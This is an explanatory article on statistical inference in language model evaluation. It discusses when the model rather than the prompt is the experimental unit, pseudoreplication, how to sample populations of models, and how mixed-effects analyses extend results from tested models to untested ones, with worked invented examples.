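# Statistical inference over populations of language models as experimental units

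## What is the experimental unit when language models are tested?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Researchers test language models somewhat as psychologists test people. They send a model a set of prompts (questions or instructions), score the replies and compare the scores between conditions. Many studies test several models and then draw a conclusion about language models in general, for instance that they answer better when the prompt asks them to check their work. That conclusion also covers models that were not tested, including ones that have not been built yet.

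The experimental unit is the thing that must be repeated independently to support a claim. A botanist who picks a hundred leaves from one tree has still sampled only one tree. For a claim about language models in general, the unit is the model, not the prompt. "Model" here means one trained set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), tested in a named version with named settings.

### The levels of a study

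The measurements in a typical study have five levels: developer, family, model, prompt and run. Developers, such as OpenAI or Google, release models in families, which are groups of sizes or versions under one name. Each model answers prompts, and it may answer the same prompt several times because most models choose their words partly at random. Each attempt is a run.

The same data can give different sample sizes, depending on what the conclusion is about. Researchers at Princeton, for example, drew on a study of 14 models from three developers, with more than 500 runs of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The sample size is 3 for a conclusion about developers, 14 for one about models, and more than 500 for one about runs.

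Benchmarks usually have far more questions than tested models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, presents benchmarks as tables with one row per tested system and one column per question. In its collection, MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. BBQ, a test for social bias, has 7 rows and 58,492 columns, so its sample size is about 409,000 if each cell counts as an observation but only seven if each model does.

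### Three thousand answers or six models

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding the instruction "check your answer" raises accuracy. Six models each answer their own set of 500 prompts, once with the instruction and once without, for a total of 3,000 different prompts. With the instruction, the models' accuracy rises by 1, 2, 4, 9, 12 and 14 percentage points, an average of 7. (These numbers are invented.) Is the sample size 3,000 prompts or 6 models?

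If the claim is that *these six models* gain on prompts of this kind, the sample size is 3,000. The models are fixed, so chance comes only from the choice of prompts and the randomness of the replies. Suppose the instruction turns a wrong answer into a right one on 16% of prompts and a right answer into a wrong one on 9%. The average gain is then 7 points, with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.9 points and a 95% confidence interval from 5.2 to 8.8.

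If the claim is that language models in general gain, the data are six numbers, one per model. Their standard deviation is 5.4 points, so the standard error is 5.4/√6, or 2.2 points. A sample this small needs a larger multiplier, which gives an interval from 1.3 to 12.7 points. That interval may still be too narrow, because it assumes the six models are independent draws from some population, and models that share ancestors or a developer may not be independent.

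Testing each model on more prompts would only slightly reduce the margin of error for a claim about language models in general. With 50,000 prompts per model instead of 500, the margin for these six models would fall from 1.8 points to about 0.2. The margin for language models in general would fall only from 5.7 points to about 5.2, because nearly all of it comes from real differences between the models.

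Researchers usually give every model the same prompts. If six models each answer the same 500 prompts, the 3,000 responses are not independent observations, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. Even for a claim about only these six models, the relevant sample size is the 500 prompts.

Statisticians describe this choice as one between fixed and random effects. A fixed effect is a quantity estimated for the particular models tested, with no claim about others. A random effect varies from model to model, and the analysis treats it as drawn from a distribution over models. The researcher's choice, rather than any property of the models, makes the same six gains fixed effects in the narrow analysis and random effects in the wide one. The equations for the wide analysis only formalize that choice.

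### Nouns, verbs and leaf bags

Psychologists met this problem with words in place of models. Herbert Clark named it in the title of his 1973 paper, "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". His argument built on earlier work by the psychologist Edmund Coleman, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells it through Coleman's thought experiment. One experimenter believes that people do better with nouns than with verbs at some task, such as spelling, and another believes the opposite. Both are wrong, because there is no difference over the whole language.

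Two experimenters each pick a limited set of nouns and verbs at random and test all their participants on that set. Because words differ in difficulty, one experimenter's nouns may happen to be a little easier than her verbs, while the other's happen to be harder. With enough participants, both differences become statistically significant, and the two publish opposite conclusions about English. Recruiting more people makes the problem worse, since it only makes the estimates of these chance differences more precise. Each result is true of the words tested, but an analysis that treats those words as fixed does not support conclusions about nouns and verbs in general.

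Clark's remedy, as Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) describe it, was a test statistic that allows for both the sample of people and the sample of words. Researchers could approximate it by combining one test across participants with another across items. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments and found that either test used alone could, in extreme cases, exceed its intended rate of false positives by a factor of at least 10. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would then give them at least 50% of the time. They also found that Clark's statistic is very conservative, and so tends to miss real effects, when items differ little or participants respond to the treatment in much the same way.

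Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagined a researcher who asks whether maple leaves rot at different speeds at depths of one metre and ten metres in a lake. The researcher fills sixteen net bags with leaves, sinks eight together at one spot at one metre and eight together at one spot at ten metres, and compares how much the leaves in each bag have rotted after a month. A significance test on the bags is legitimate, but it can show only that the two spots differ, because two spots at the same depth might have differed as much. Hurlbert wrote that the experimental units are the places where the bags lie, and that the bags are measuring instruments.

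Hurlbert called this generalization from bags to depths pseudoreplication. In the terms used here, it means counting repeated measurements of one unit, or near-copies of it, as independent units. He checked 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found it in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics. He considered eight bags at one spot a good design for a claim about that spot, and located the error in combining that design with an analysis meant to support a claim about the whole depth.

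The example carries over closely to language models, with prompts corresponding to bags and models to places. Suppose a researcher compares one open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with one closed model on 500 prompts and concludes that openness makes the difference. With only one model of each kind, the researcher can't separate the effect of openness from other differences between the two models. Pooling the answers of six models into a sample of 3,000 is a different mistake. Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, named three common forms of pseudoreplication: simple, temporal and sacrificial. The pooled analysis is sacrificial, because true replicates exist but the analyst ignores the differences among them. Reanalysing the same data by model fixes this mistake, but the comparison of one open model with one closed model needs more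 models.

Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to language models. They asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to count how often a word occurs in a list, with 500 new lists per condition. On 20-item lists made up of "mango" and "peach", GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list. Accuracy rose to 76.2% when the list came first. With the question first and the words changed to "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy was 29.6%.

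The textbook margin of error for a score of 48.2% on 500 trials is about 4.4 points. It covers only random variation in which lists were drawn, so it is a lower bound on the uncertainty in the claim "GPT-4 can count 20-item lists this well". Reporting the score with that margin assumes that wording and vocabulary make no difference.

The percentages come from an old model and should not be used to judge current ones, but the reasoning does not depend on them. Ball and colleagues applied it to wordings and inputs. They repeated the counting task on three other models and found similar sensitivity in most comparisons, but they did not treat the four models as a sample from a larger population. The same reasoning applies to the choice of models. A researcher who tests six models and draws conclusions about "language models" assumes that another six would have given the same result.

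Sometimes that assumption is true. Ball and colleagues point out that every experiment rightly ignores countless details, such as the colour of the experimenter's socks. There is no general way to tell the harmless details from the harmful ones in advance, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to ignore a source of variation. That seems right for the choice of model, since a study with several models can easily check whether their results differ.

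### Statistics that generalise over questions

Recent work on the statistics of evaluation has taken up much of this reasoning, but mostly for questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asked researchers to imagine the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The score on question *i* is then $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that question over many runs and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one run, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. For *n* independent questions with one run each, the variance of the average score is

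$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

The first term in the numerator is the variation between questions, and the second is the average noise between runs. If the model answers every question *K* times, the noise term shrinks by a factor of *K* and the question term does not change. In Miller's example, answers are scored right or wrong, and the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second answer to each question then cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller warns against treating all the repeated answers as independent draws, an error also known as pseudoreplication.

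Related questions raise the same difficulty. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for that grouping with real data, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

All of this also applies one level up, with prompts in place of runs and models in place of questions. Miller did not extend it this way, and the *n* in his formulas counts questions. He had no need to, because he compares two particular models, as a company choosing between two products would.

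The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since made a similar distinction in official guidance. Its February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Evaluators often conflate the two. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite) and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that combines fixed and random effects and can handle right-or-wrong scores.

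Confidence intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because they account for the selection of the questions, so some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The distinction between these particular questions and the population they represent is like the earlier one between "these six models" and "language models".

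NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, reports accuracy separately for each model. Its example of a random effect is question difficulty, and it splits variance into a part between questions and a part within them. "Generalized" therefore means extended to further questions for a given model. The definition does not cover extending results from the 22 models to other models.

Newer methods address the same two sources of variation. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, object that average accuracy overlooks the randomness of a model's output and the differences between benchmark items. They start from item response theory, a family of methods that examiners use to estimate candidates' ability and the difficulty of questions together. These methods improve estimates of how good a particular model is, but narrower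 error bars on each of 22 models still describe only those 22 models.

### When the unit includes software

Many current tests run an agent, which is a model inside software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. Stanford AIMS Lab treats the model alone as the tested subject in knowledge benchmarks, but the model and scaffold together in agent benchmarks, because the scaffold's search strategy, tool use and error recovery contribute substantially to the score. If an ability estimate from an agent benchmark is attributed only to the model, it therefore partly measures the scaffold.

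In the Stanford collection, SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to resolve reported issues in real software projects, has 500 tasks and 134 rows, and each row is a combination of a model and a scaffold. If one model appears in ten scaffolds, those ten rows are ten systems but only one model. A researcher can learn a good deal from them about how much scaffolds matter for that model, but counting them as ten models would be pseudoreplication.

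Here too, the unit depends on the claim. When every model runs in the same scaffold, a researcher can treat the model as the unit, but the conclusion applies only to models in that scaffold. When each developer's model runs in that developer's own scaffold, researchers cannot separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, so the unit has to be the whole system. Settings can change scores even without tools. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same model scores differently on the same items under two prompt formats. A report therefore needs to give a model's version, settings and scaffold, as well as its name, to identify the unit tested.

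## Which population of models is a result about, and can it be sampled?

A researcher who has tested six models may write that "language models answer better when told to check their work". This claim could be about those six models, every model now available, the models people use, or models that do not exist yet. Each is a possible target population, the set of models a claim is about. Results that settle whether the claim is true for one population can be nearly useless for another.

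To sample a population, a researcher needs a list of its members. The sampling frame is the list from which the tested models actually came. A telephone directory, for example, is a sampling frame for a town's residents, but it misses everyone without a listed number. Lists of language models have similar gaps, often larger ones.

### Four target populations

A claim about only the models tested needs no sampling of models, because the researcher has measured every member of the population. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive and not extending them to other models.

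A claim about all models now available depends on what counts as a model. The largest public collection is Hugging Face's hub, where developers publish open-weight models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. That total includes image classifiers as well as text generators, and copies that users have repackaged to run on their own computers. It leaves out closed models, which are available only through the developer's service or a partner's. "The average available model" is undefined until the researcher decides whether a repackaged copy is a separate member of the population.

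A claim about models in use gives each model a weight. If $\theta_i$ is the effect in model *i* and $w_i$ is that model's share of use, the target is

$$\theta_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives the average over models instead. The two averages can differ greatly because use is concentrated in a few models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of the 714,018 models on the hub accounted for 80% of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers a later and larger hub, found that 2,875 of 1.88 million models accounted for 49.6%. Differences in date and filtering may explain part of the gap between these figures.

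Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that bots and automated software tests download the same models repeatedly, which inflates the totals for small models in particular. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to many customers adds only one download. Still, the report found that all the usage data it could obtain correlated strongly with downloads. Closed models have no downloads to count, so weighting open and closed models together requires another measure, such as traffic through a service that offers both.

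When use is concentrated in a few models, testing those few can cover most of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tested models account for 80% of use and their weighted average gain is 7 points. If the average gain in the remaining 20% is between 0 and 15 points, the overall gain must be between 5.6 and 8.6 points. This conclusion requires a defensible range for the untested models, but it doesn't require random sampling.

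Future models, the fourth target, have no list at all.

### What the available lists leave out

Researchers can choose from several kinds of list, and each has a characteristic bias.

| Sampling frame | What it has too much of | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's model list | That developer's current products | Retired versions, internal models, all other developers |
| A catalogue covering many developers | Commercial models in current demand | Delisted models, most fine-tuned versions |
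| The Hugging Face hub | Small open models and their derivatives | Closed models, unpublished fine-tuned versions |
| A leaderboard | Models that someone chose to enter or could afford to run | Costly models, models likely to score badly |
| A database of notable models | Large, well-publicised models | Ordinary small models and derivatives |

Fine-tuned versions are models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. Many are never shared outside the company that made them. Internal models, which a developer trains and tests but does not release, are not on any public list.

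Results are missing from leaderboards in systematic ways, so a leaderboard is not a ready-made sample of models. Stanford AIMS Lab lists four common reasons for the gaps: older models have been tested on fewer questions, expensive models are run on fewer benchmarks, closed models cannot be evaluated on tests that require running the weights locally, and some models are not evaluated on benchmarks where they would probably score poorly. The last reason is especially damaging because the chance that a result appears then depends on the result itself.

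The number of entries on a leaderboard can also mislead. In the Stanford collection, a Korean-language leaderboard has 1,159 rows, while Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, has 19. Terminal-Bench, a test of computer administration tasks, has 128 entries but only 42 distinct models, because many entries are the same model run in different software.

A simple random draw from the Hugging Face hub would be a fair sample of repositories but a very poor guide to what people use, because most of the models drawn would be obscure. If a researcher drew 1,000 of the 714,018 models at random, the chance of missing all of the 249 most downloaded would be about 70%.

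A commercial catalogue, by contrast, leans towards major developers. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, tested 105 models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Major US, Chinese and enterprise developers made 87 of them. The other 18 were small open models, models tuned to have a persona, and one search model. Parikh asked each model 96 questions, eight times each. The questions, such as "Name a tree", had many acceptable one-word answers.

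One of the prompts was to pick a word. Across all the models, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The figure was 49% among the 87 models from major developers and 28% among the other 18. If the panel had instead had 18 models from major developers and 87 others, answering at the same rates, the overall figure would have been about 32%. The 46% therefore applies to this mixture of models, and a researcher who drew mainly from the hub could have reported a much lower number without making any error.

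Other findings from the same study depend less on the mixture. The two groups had the same most common answer in 82 of the 96 categories. Leaving out any one family barely changed Parikh's ranking of the models by how unusual their answers were.

Parikh's data also show how quickly a catalogue loses models. The design called for 80,640 answers, but Parikh collected 78,708, mostly because some models left the catalogue before the longer set of questions was ready. A researcher who drew up the list a few months later would not have known that those models were missing.

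### Choosing by developer, size and release date

Stratified selection reduces the influence of a lopsided list. The researcher divides the list into groups, called strata, and chooses models from each one. Developer, size and release date are natural ways to group the models because each may affect how a model responds to a treatment.

The information needed to form strata is only partly available. For open models, the hub records a creation date, a task and a download count, though *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) warns that the oldest models all carry the same placeholder date. *Economies of Open Intelligence* took model sizes from the hub's file records where it could and otherwise estimated them from file sizes. For closed models, *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers routinely keep even the number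 of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) secret. Researchers then have to use a stand-in for size, such as the product names Parikh used to pick out the smaller models of major developers.

Suppose a list has 100 models, and a researcher can afford to test eight. The researcher forms four groups by developer and size, splits each into an older and a newer half, and draws one model at random from each half. The table shows the result for an experiment on the "check your answer" instruction. (All the numbers are invented.)

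| Group | Models on the list | Models drawn | Listed models per model drawn | Average gain in points | Share of use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Major developers, large models | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| Major developers, small models | 10 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| Other developers, large models | 20 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 15% |
| Other developers, small models | 60 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 5% |

The unweighted average of the eight gains is 6 points. Weighting each group by the number of models in it gives 9 points, which estimates the average gain across the whole list. Weighting each group by how much people use its models gives 3.5 points, which estimates the average gain per use if the gain does not depend on usage within each group. Most papers would report the unweighted average, which estimates neither of these.

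A simple random draw of eight from this list would include, on average, about five small models from other developers and fewer than one large model from a major developer. Stratification guarantees that the large models appear, and the weights keep them from influencing the estimate more than their share of the target population warrants.

Eight models allow only one from each half, so the researcher cannot tell how much models of the same kind and age differ from one another. Taking two from each half would make that possible but would require testing 16 models. Making every developer a separate stratum would multiply that number again.

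### How recent studies chose their models

Published studies usually choose models for convenience or variety and explain the choice briefly. *Not What, But How* (2026), an audit of how models phrase their answers to Reddit posts, generated about 1.1 million responses, all from three open models, one each from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Ministral families. The paper's stated reason for choosing them is that they span three families and three sizes. However, the sizes (8, 12 and 14 billion parameters) cover a narrow range compared with the models on the market, and each family appears at only one size. A difference between the Llama and Ministral results could therefore come from the family or from the size.

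*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used three small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. It used instruction-tuned versions of the open models so that they could take questions in the same format as GPT-4o. That is a good way to compare the four fairly, but it has no bearing on whether they represent other models.

Some studies use one vendor on purpose. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 articles from two conferences and kept only those that used OpenAI's models. They chose a single vendor mainly because it allowed one common setup for repeating the experiments and because more than 70% of the articles they reviewed used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of the studies seemed fit to repeat, but only five were complete enough to run,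 and they could not fully reproduce any of the five.

They acknowledge that the choice limits their findings to one provider. The limit is modest for claims about published software engineering research, because OpenAI's models appeared in 69 of the 85 articles. It is more serious for claims about commercial language models in general, which would have to assume that other developers update and retire their models as OpenAI does.

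Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses results from 14 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models to advise a government agency on evaluating language models in general. The researchers found that, among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They describe the findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, but this caveat does not cover the choice of developers.

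Models from three developers are enough to support part of the argument. The comment warns that people who deploy AI systems cannot assume a more accurate model is also more reliable, and a few clear counterexamples would justify that warning however the researchers found them. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy describes a tendency, so it depends on which models were sampled. The 14 models may be a large part of the population of leading commercial models, but the study provides no direct evidence about open models or models from developers in China.

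### The objection that nobody drew these models at random

In all these studies the researchers picked the models deliberately, and critics can object that this undermines any statistical claim about other models. The formula for the standard error of an average over models is based on random sampling. If the researchers chose models that were familiar, cheap or easy to access, the formula still produces a number, but that number may not measure how far the sample average is likely to be from the population average.

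Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that researchers cannot simply borrow the statistical assumptions of human research, because language models are neither individual participants in the usual sense nor populations of people who vary independently. Lin also warns that a finding in GPT-4 may not carry over to Llama or Claude, because models that seem similar can function differently if their design and training differ.

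The objection is correct about the default analysis. Statisticians have two replies, and each supports a different kind of claim.

#### The design-based reply

In design-based inference, the randomness comes from something the researcher did. The effects in the models are fixed numbers, and chance enters only through the random draw that decided which models to test. If a list has *N* models and the researcher draws *n* of them at random, the variance of the sample average is

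$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{\theta}) = \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S^2}{n}$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the effects among all the models on the list. The formula ignores the noise from using a limited number of prompts.

The first factor matters when the list is short. Drawing six models from a list of ten makes the standard error 37% smaller than drawing six from an unlimited population, because the sample includes most of the list. With a list of 1,000, the reduction is less than 0.5%. If the researcher tests every model on the list, the sampling error between models is zero.

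This argument requires no assumption about how developers produced the models or whether any of them are related, but its conclusion applies only to the models on the list. For example, a random draw from OpenRouter's catalogue supports a claim about the models in that catalogue on the day of the draw.

The random draw also has to be from the population the result is about. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) started with 1,280 models that ranked high on the hub for likes, downloads or current popularity, and narrowed them to 60 active ones. It then drew 331 discussion threads at random for each of two types of model, aiming for a 5% margin of error with 95% confidence. That margin applies only to threads about the selected models. It can't be extended to all models, because the models were not chosen at random.

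A researcher can randomly assign, separately for each model, which prompts carry the "check your answer" instruction. A difference in accuracy beyond what chance would produce is then an effect of the instruction on that model, however the model was chosen for the study. An improvement in even one model is enough to refute the claim that the instruction never helps, but it doesn't establish the average effect in models the researcher did not test.

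Researchers cannot randomly assign properties that a model already has, such as its developer or its design. König and colleagues point out that newer models differ from older ones in both architecture and training data. If the newer models score higher, researchers cannot tell from that comparison which difference is responsible.

#### The model-based reply

In model-based inference, the randomness belongs to an assumed process that produces models. The researcher treats the tested models and the untested ones as exchangeable, which means that swapping their labels would not change what the researcher expects to find. In symbols, the joint distribution of the effects is the same in any order:

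$$p(\theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots, \theta_n) = p(\theta_{\pi(1)}, \theta_{\pi(2)}, \ldots, \theta_{\pi(n)})$$

for every reordering $\pi$. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition, since exchangeable effects may be correlated with one another.

Whether models are exchangeable depends on what the researcher knows. If the researcher knows that the instruction helps small models more than large ones, a small model and a large one are not exchangeable. The researcher can still treat small models as exchangeable with each other, and large models likewise. Adding size to the analysis this way replaces an implausible assumption with a weaker one.

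König and colleagues use "exchangeability" in a causal sense, to mean that the outcomes models would have with and without a treatment are independent of which models received it. Their condition concerns whether treated and untreated models can be compared fairly, while the one here concerns whether a result extends from tested models to others. A study can meet either condition without meeting the other.

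Researchers need to justify assuming that tested and untested models are exchangeable, because calculations on the tested models alone cannot prove it. They can make the assumption more credible by naming the process that produced the models ("instruction-following models that major developers released in 2025 and 2026") and by showing that the models' results did not influence which ones were chosen. Plotting the effect against model size and release date can reveal differences that the assumption ignores. Researchers can also leave out one developer's models at a time and check whether the remaining models predict their results. Models that share weights or training data need further treatment.

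The two replies work well together. A researcher who already has access to a catalogue can draw models at random within strata with little extra effort, which justifies a claim about the catalogue. Exchangeability is then needed only to extend that claim to models outside the catalogue.

### Inference over a collection of models

Work on the data kernel perspective space is a formal example of the model-based approach. The method represents each model as a point on a map, and models with similar answers lie close together. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) developed theory for the map. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) used the map to predict the properties of models.

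To build the map, a researcher gives the same *m* queries to each of *n* models and collects *r* answers to every query. An embedding function turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researcher averages these lists over the *r* repeats and stacks the averages into a table $\bar{X}_i$ for model *i*, with one row per query. The distance between two models is

$$D_{ii'} = \frac{1}{m}\left\lVert \bar{X}_i - \bar{X}_{i'} \right\rVert_F$$

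where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared differences between the two tables. A technique called multidimensional scaling then places the *n* models in a space with few dimensions, keeping the distances between them as close as possible to those in *D*.

Now suppose the researcher knows some property $y_i$ of each model, such as whether its training data included sensitive material, and wants to predict that property for a new model. Helm and colleagues assume more than exchangeability here. They assume that the pairs of models and properties, $(f_1, y_1), \ldots, (f_n, y_n)$, are independent draws from a single distribution, and that the new model is an independent draw from the same population of models.

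Under these and some technical assumptions, they prove two results about prediction error. First, for any fixed number of models, the error from using the estimated map approaches the error from using the true one as the number of queries and repeats grows. This removes the error in locating the models, but not the error from having only a few of them. Second, when the number of models also grows, any prediction method that would approach the best performance available to it on the true map also does so on the estimated map.

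For a fixed collection of models, the results of Acharyya and colleagues require enough answers from each model but no distribution over models. For a growing collection, they assume that the models' underlying positions are independent draws from one distribution. The first case corresponds to a claim about the models tested, and the second to a claim about a population.

In one of their first two experiments, Helm and colleagues made 550 "models" from a single model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Each version had a different sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher placed before every query. Half the sentences were about his work in statistics and half about his involvement in eugenics. They then predicted how often each version would answer "yes" to "Was RA Fisher great?" from its answers to 100 other queries. Prediction improved with more versions and more queries, although extra versions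 helped little when there were few queries.

The other experiment used 50 versions of the same base model, each made by training a small add-on set of weights on a different sample of questions and answers. For 25 versions, the samples included some material on politics and government, which stood in for sensitive information.

Independent draws are a reasonable assumption in both cases because the researchers created the populations themselves. Creating them this way also made them narrow, since one consists of a single model under 550 prompts and the other of 50 fine-tuned versions of a single base model. The theorems would also apply to a varied collection of commercial models, but independence would be much harder to defend.

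### Why future models are the hardest target

Researchers cannot randomly sample models that do not yet exist, so a claim about future models has to be based on a statistical model. It needs the least plausible assumption, that later models will come from the same process as earlier ones. Developers continually change their methods, sometimes in response to published findings. For example, if telling a model to check its answer raises accuracy, a developer can train the next model to check without being told, and the instruction may then no longer raise accuracy.

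Parikh's results show that a trend across model releases can reverse. The study scored each model by how unusual its answers were, in bits, where one extra bit means that the answers were on average half as likely among the other models. Among Anthropic's Claude models, the score fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. A researcher extending that trend would have expected later models to stay conventional, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional across releases, so Claude's history would not have reliably predicted theirs either.

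The model behind a product name can change. Stanford AIMS Lab cites research by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy on certain tasks fell from 84% to 51% within three months. Lin concludes that evidence that a test gives reliable scores does not carry over to a new version of the model.

Extrapolation from small models to large ones sometimes works. König and colleagues cite a case in which Bi and colleagues accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions can fail when the mix of training data changes, and small models cannot reveal a behaviour that appears only above a certain size. König and colleagues conclude that experiments on small models cannot by themselves establish that a pattern will hold at larger scale, so someone has to check it on larger models.

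Researchers can run a similar check over time by estimating an effect from models released before a chosen date, publishing a prediction for the next releases, and testing those models when they appear. A correct prediction supports the claim for the period tested and for developers and model types like those in the study. A prediction about six months of releases is much easier to defend than one about language models with no time limit.

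## How does a mixed-effects analysis generalise from tested models to untested ones?

Researchers who treat tested and untested models as members of one population usually use a mixed-effects analysis to estimate results for the untested models from those of the tested ones. This is the kind of regression that Keller and colleagues applied to benchmark questions. It estimates how much the models differ from one another and uses those differences to set the margin of error.

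### Building the equation

Take the experiment on the instruction "check your answer". Let $y_{mi}$ be 1 if model *m* answers prompt *i* correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $x_{mi}$ be 1 if the prompt carries the instruction and 0 otherwise. A model that answers the same prompt both ways contributes two such observations. The analysis describes $p_{mi}$, the probability of a correct answer. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so the regression works with its logit, the logarithm of the odds:

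$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A logit can take any value, so adding effects together never produces an impossible probability. The simplest equation has a starting level and an effect of the instruction:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{mi}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{mi}$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average treatment effect in logits. The same effect in logits changes accuracy by different amounts depending on the model's starting accuracy. An effect of 0.41 raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, but from 90% only to about 93%. To get the average effect in percentage points, a researcher has to calculate each model's predicted accuracy with and without the instruction and then average the differences.

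This equation treats all models and prompts as alike. Models differ in ability, so the next version gives each one a random intercept, $u_{0m}$, which raises or lowers its accuracy in both conditions. Models may also respond differently to the instruction, so each one gets a random slope, $u_{1m}$, which adds to or subtracts from the average effect. Prompts vary in the same two ways and get their own terms, $w_{0i}$ and $w_{1i}$:

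$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{mi}) = \beta_0 + u_{0m} + w_{0i} + (\beta_1 + u_{1m} + w_{1i})\,x_{mi}$$

The analysis assumes that the two model terms come from a joint normal distribution:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u_{0m} \\ u_{1m} \end{pmatrix} \sim N\!\left(\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_0^2 & r\sigma_0\tau \\ r\sigma_0\tau & \tau^2 \end{pmatrix}\right)$$

The instruction's effect on model *m* is $\beta_1 + u_{1m}$, and τ is the standard deviation of that effect across models. The correlation *r* is negative if the instruction helps weak models more than strong ones.

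The prompt effects are crossed with the model effects, meaning every model answers every prompt. An analysis without prompt terms would count one lucky choice of prompts as separate evidence from each model.

Crossed intercepts for models and prompts leave out the interactions between them. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits random intercepts for brand, language, provider and prompt. According to the paper, the remaining variance contains both noise and interactions, such as one provider's model reacting unusually to one language.

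Papers often write these terms in the notation of statistical software, where (1 | model) means a random intercept for each model and (1 + x | model) adds a random slope for x.

### Twelve invented models

Suppose a researcher tests 12 unrelated models, each on its own prompts. The average effect of the instruction is 10 percentage points, and τ is 12 points. Each model's measured effect also has a sampling error of 5 points because the number of prompts is limited. τ and the sampling error add as squares, so the 12 measured effects have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{12^2 + 5^2} = 13$ points. (The example uses percentage points instead of logits to keep the arithmetic simple.)

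If the claim is only about these 12 models, only the sampling error counts:

$$SE_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{12}} = 1.44$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.2 to 12.8 points.

If the claim is about the population the models came from, the variation between models counts too:

$$SE_{\text{random}} = \sqrt{\frac{12^2 + 5^2}{12}} = \frac{13}{\sqrt{12}} = 3.75$$

The researcher estimated the spread from only 12 numbers, so the multiplier comes from a *t* distribution with 11 degrees of freedom and is 2.20 instead of 1.96. The interval runs from 1.7 to 18.3 points.

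That interval is for the average effect across the population. Someone who is about to use the instruction with a thirteenth model needs a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the effect in the next model. It combines the spread of the models with the uncertainty about their average:

$$10 \pm 2.20\sqrt{12^2 + 3.75^2}$$

This gives a range from about −18 to 38 points. Some statisticians use one fewer degree of freedom, which gives the same limits after rounding.

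| Question | Standard deviation of the error, in points | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| What is the average effect in these 12 models? | 1.44 | 7.2 to 12.8 |
| What is the average effect in the population? | 3.75 | 1.7 to 18.3 |
| What is the true effect in the next model? | 12.6 | about −18 to 38 |

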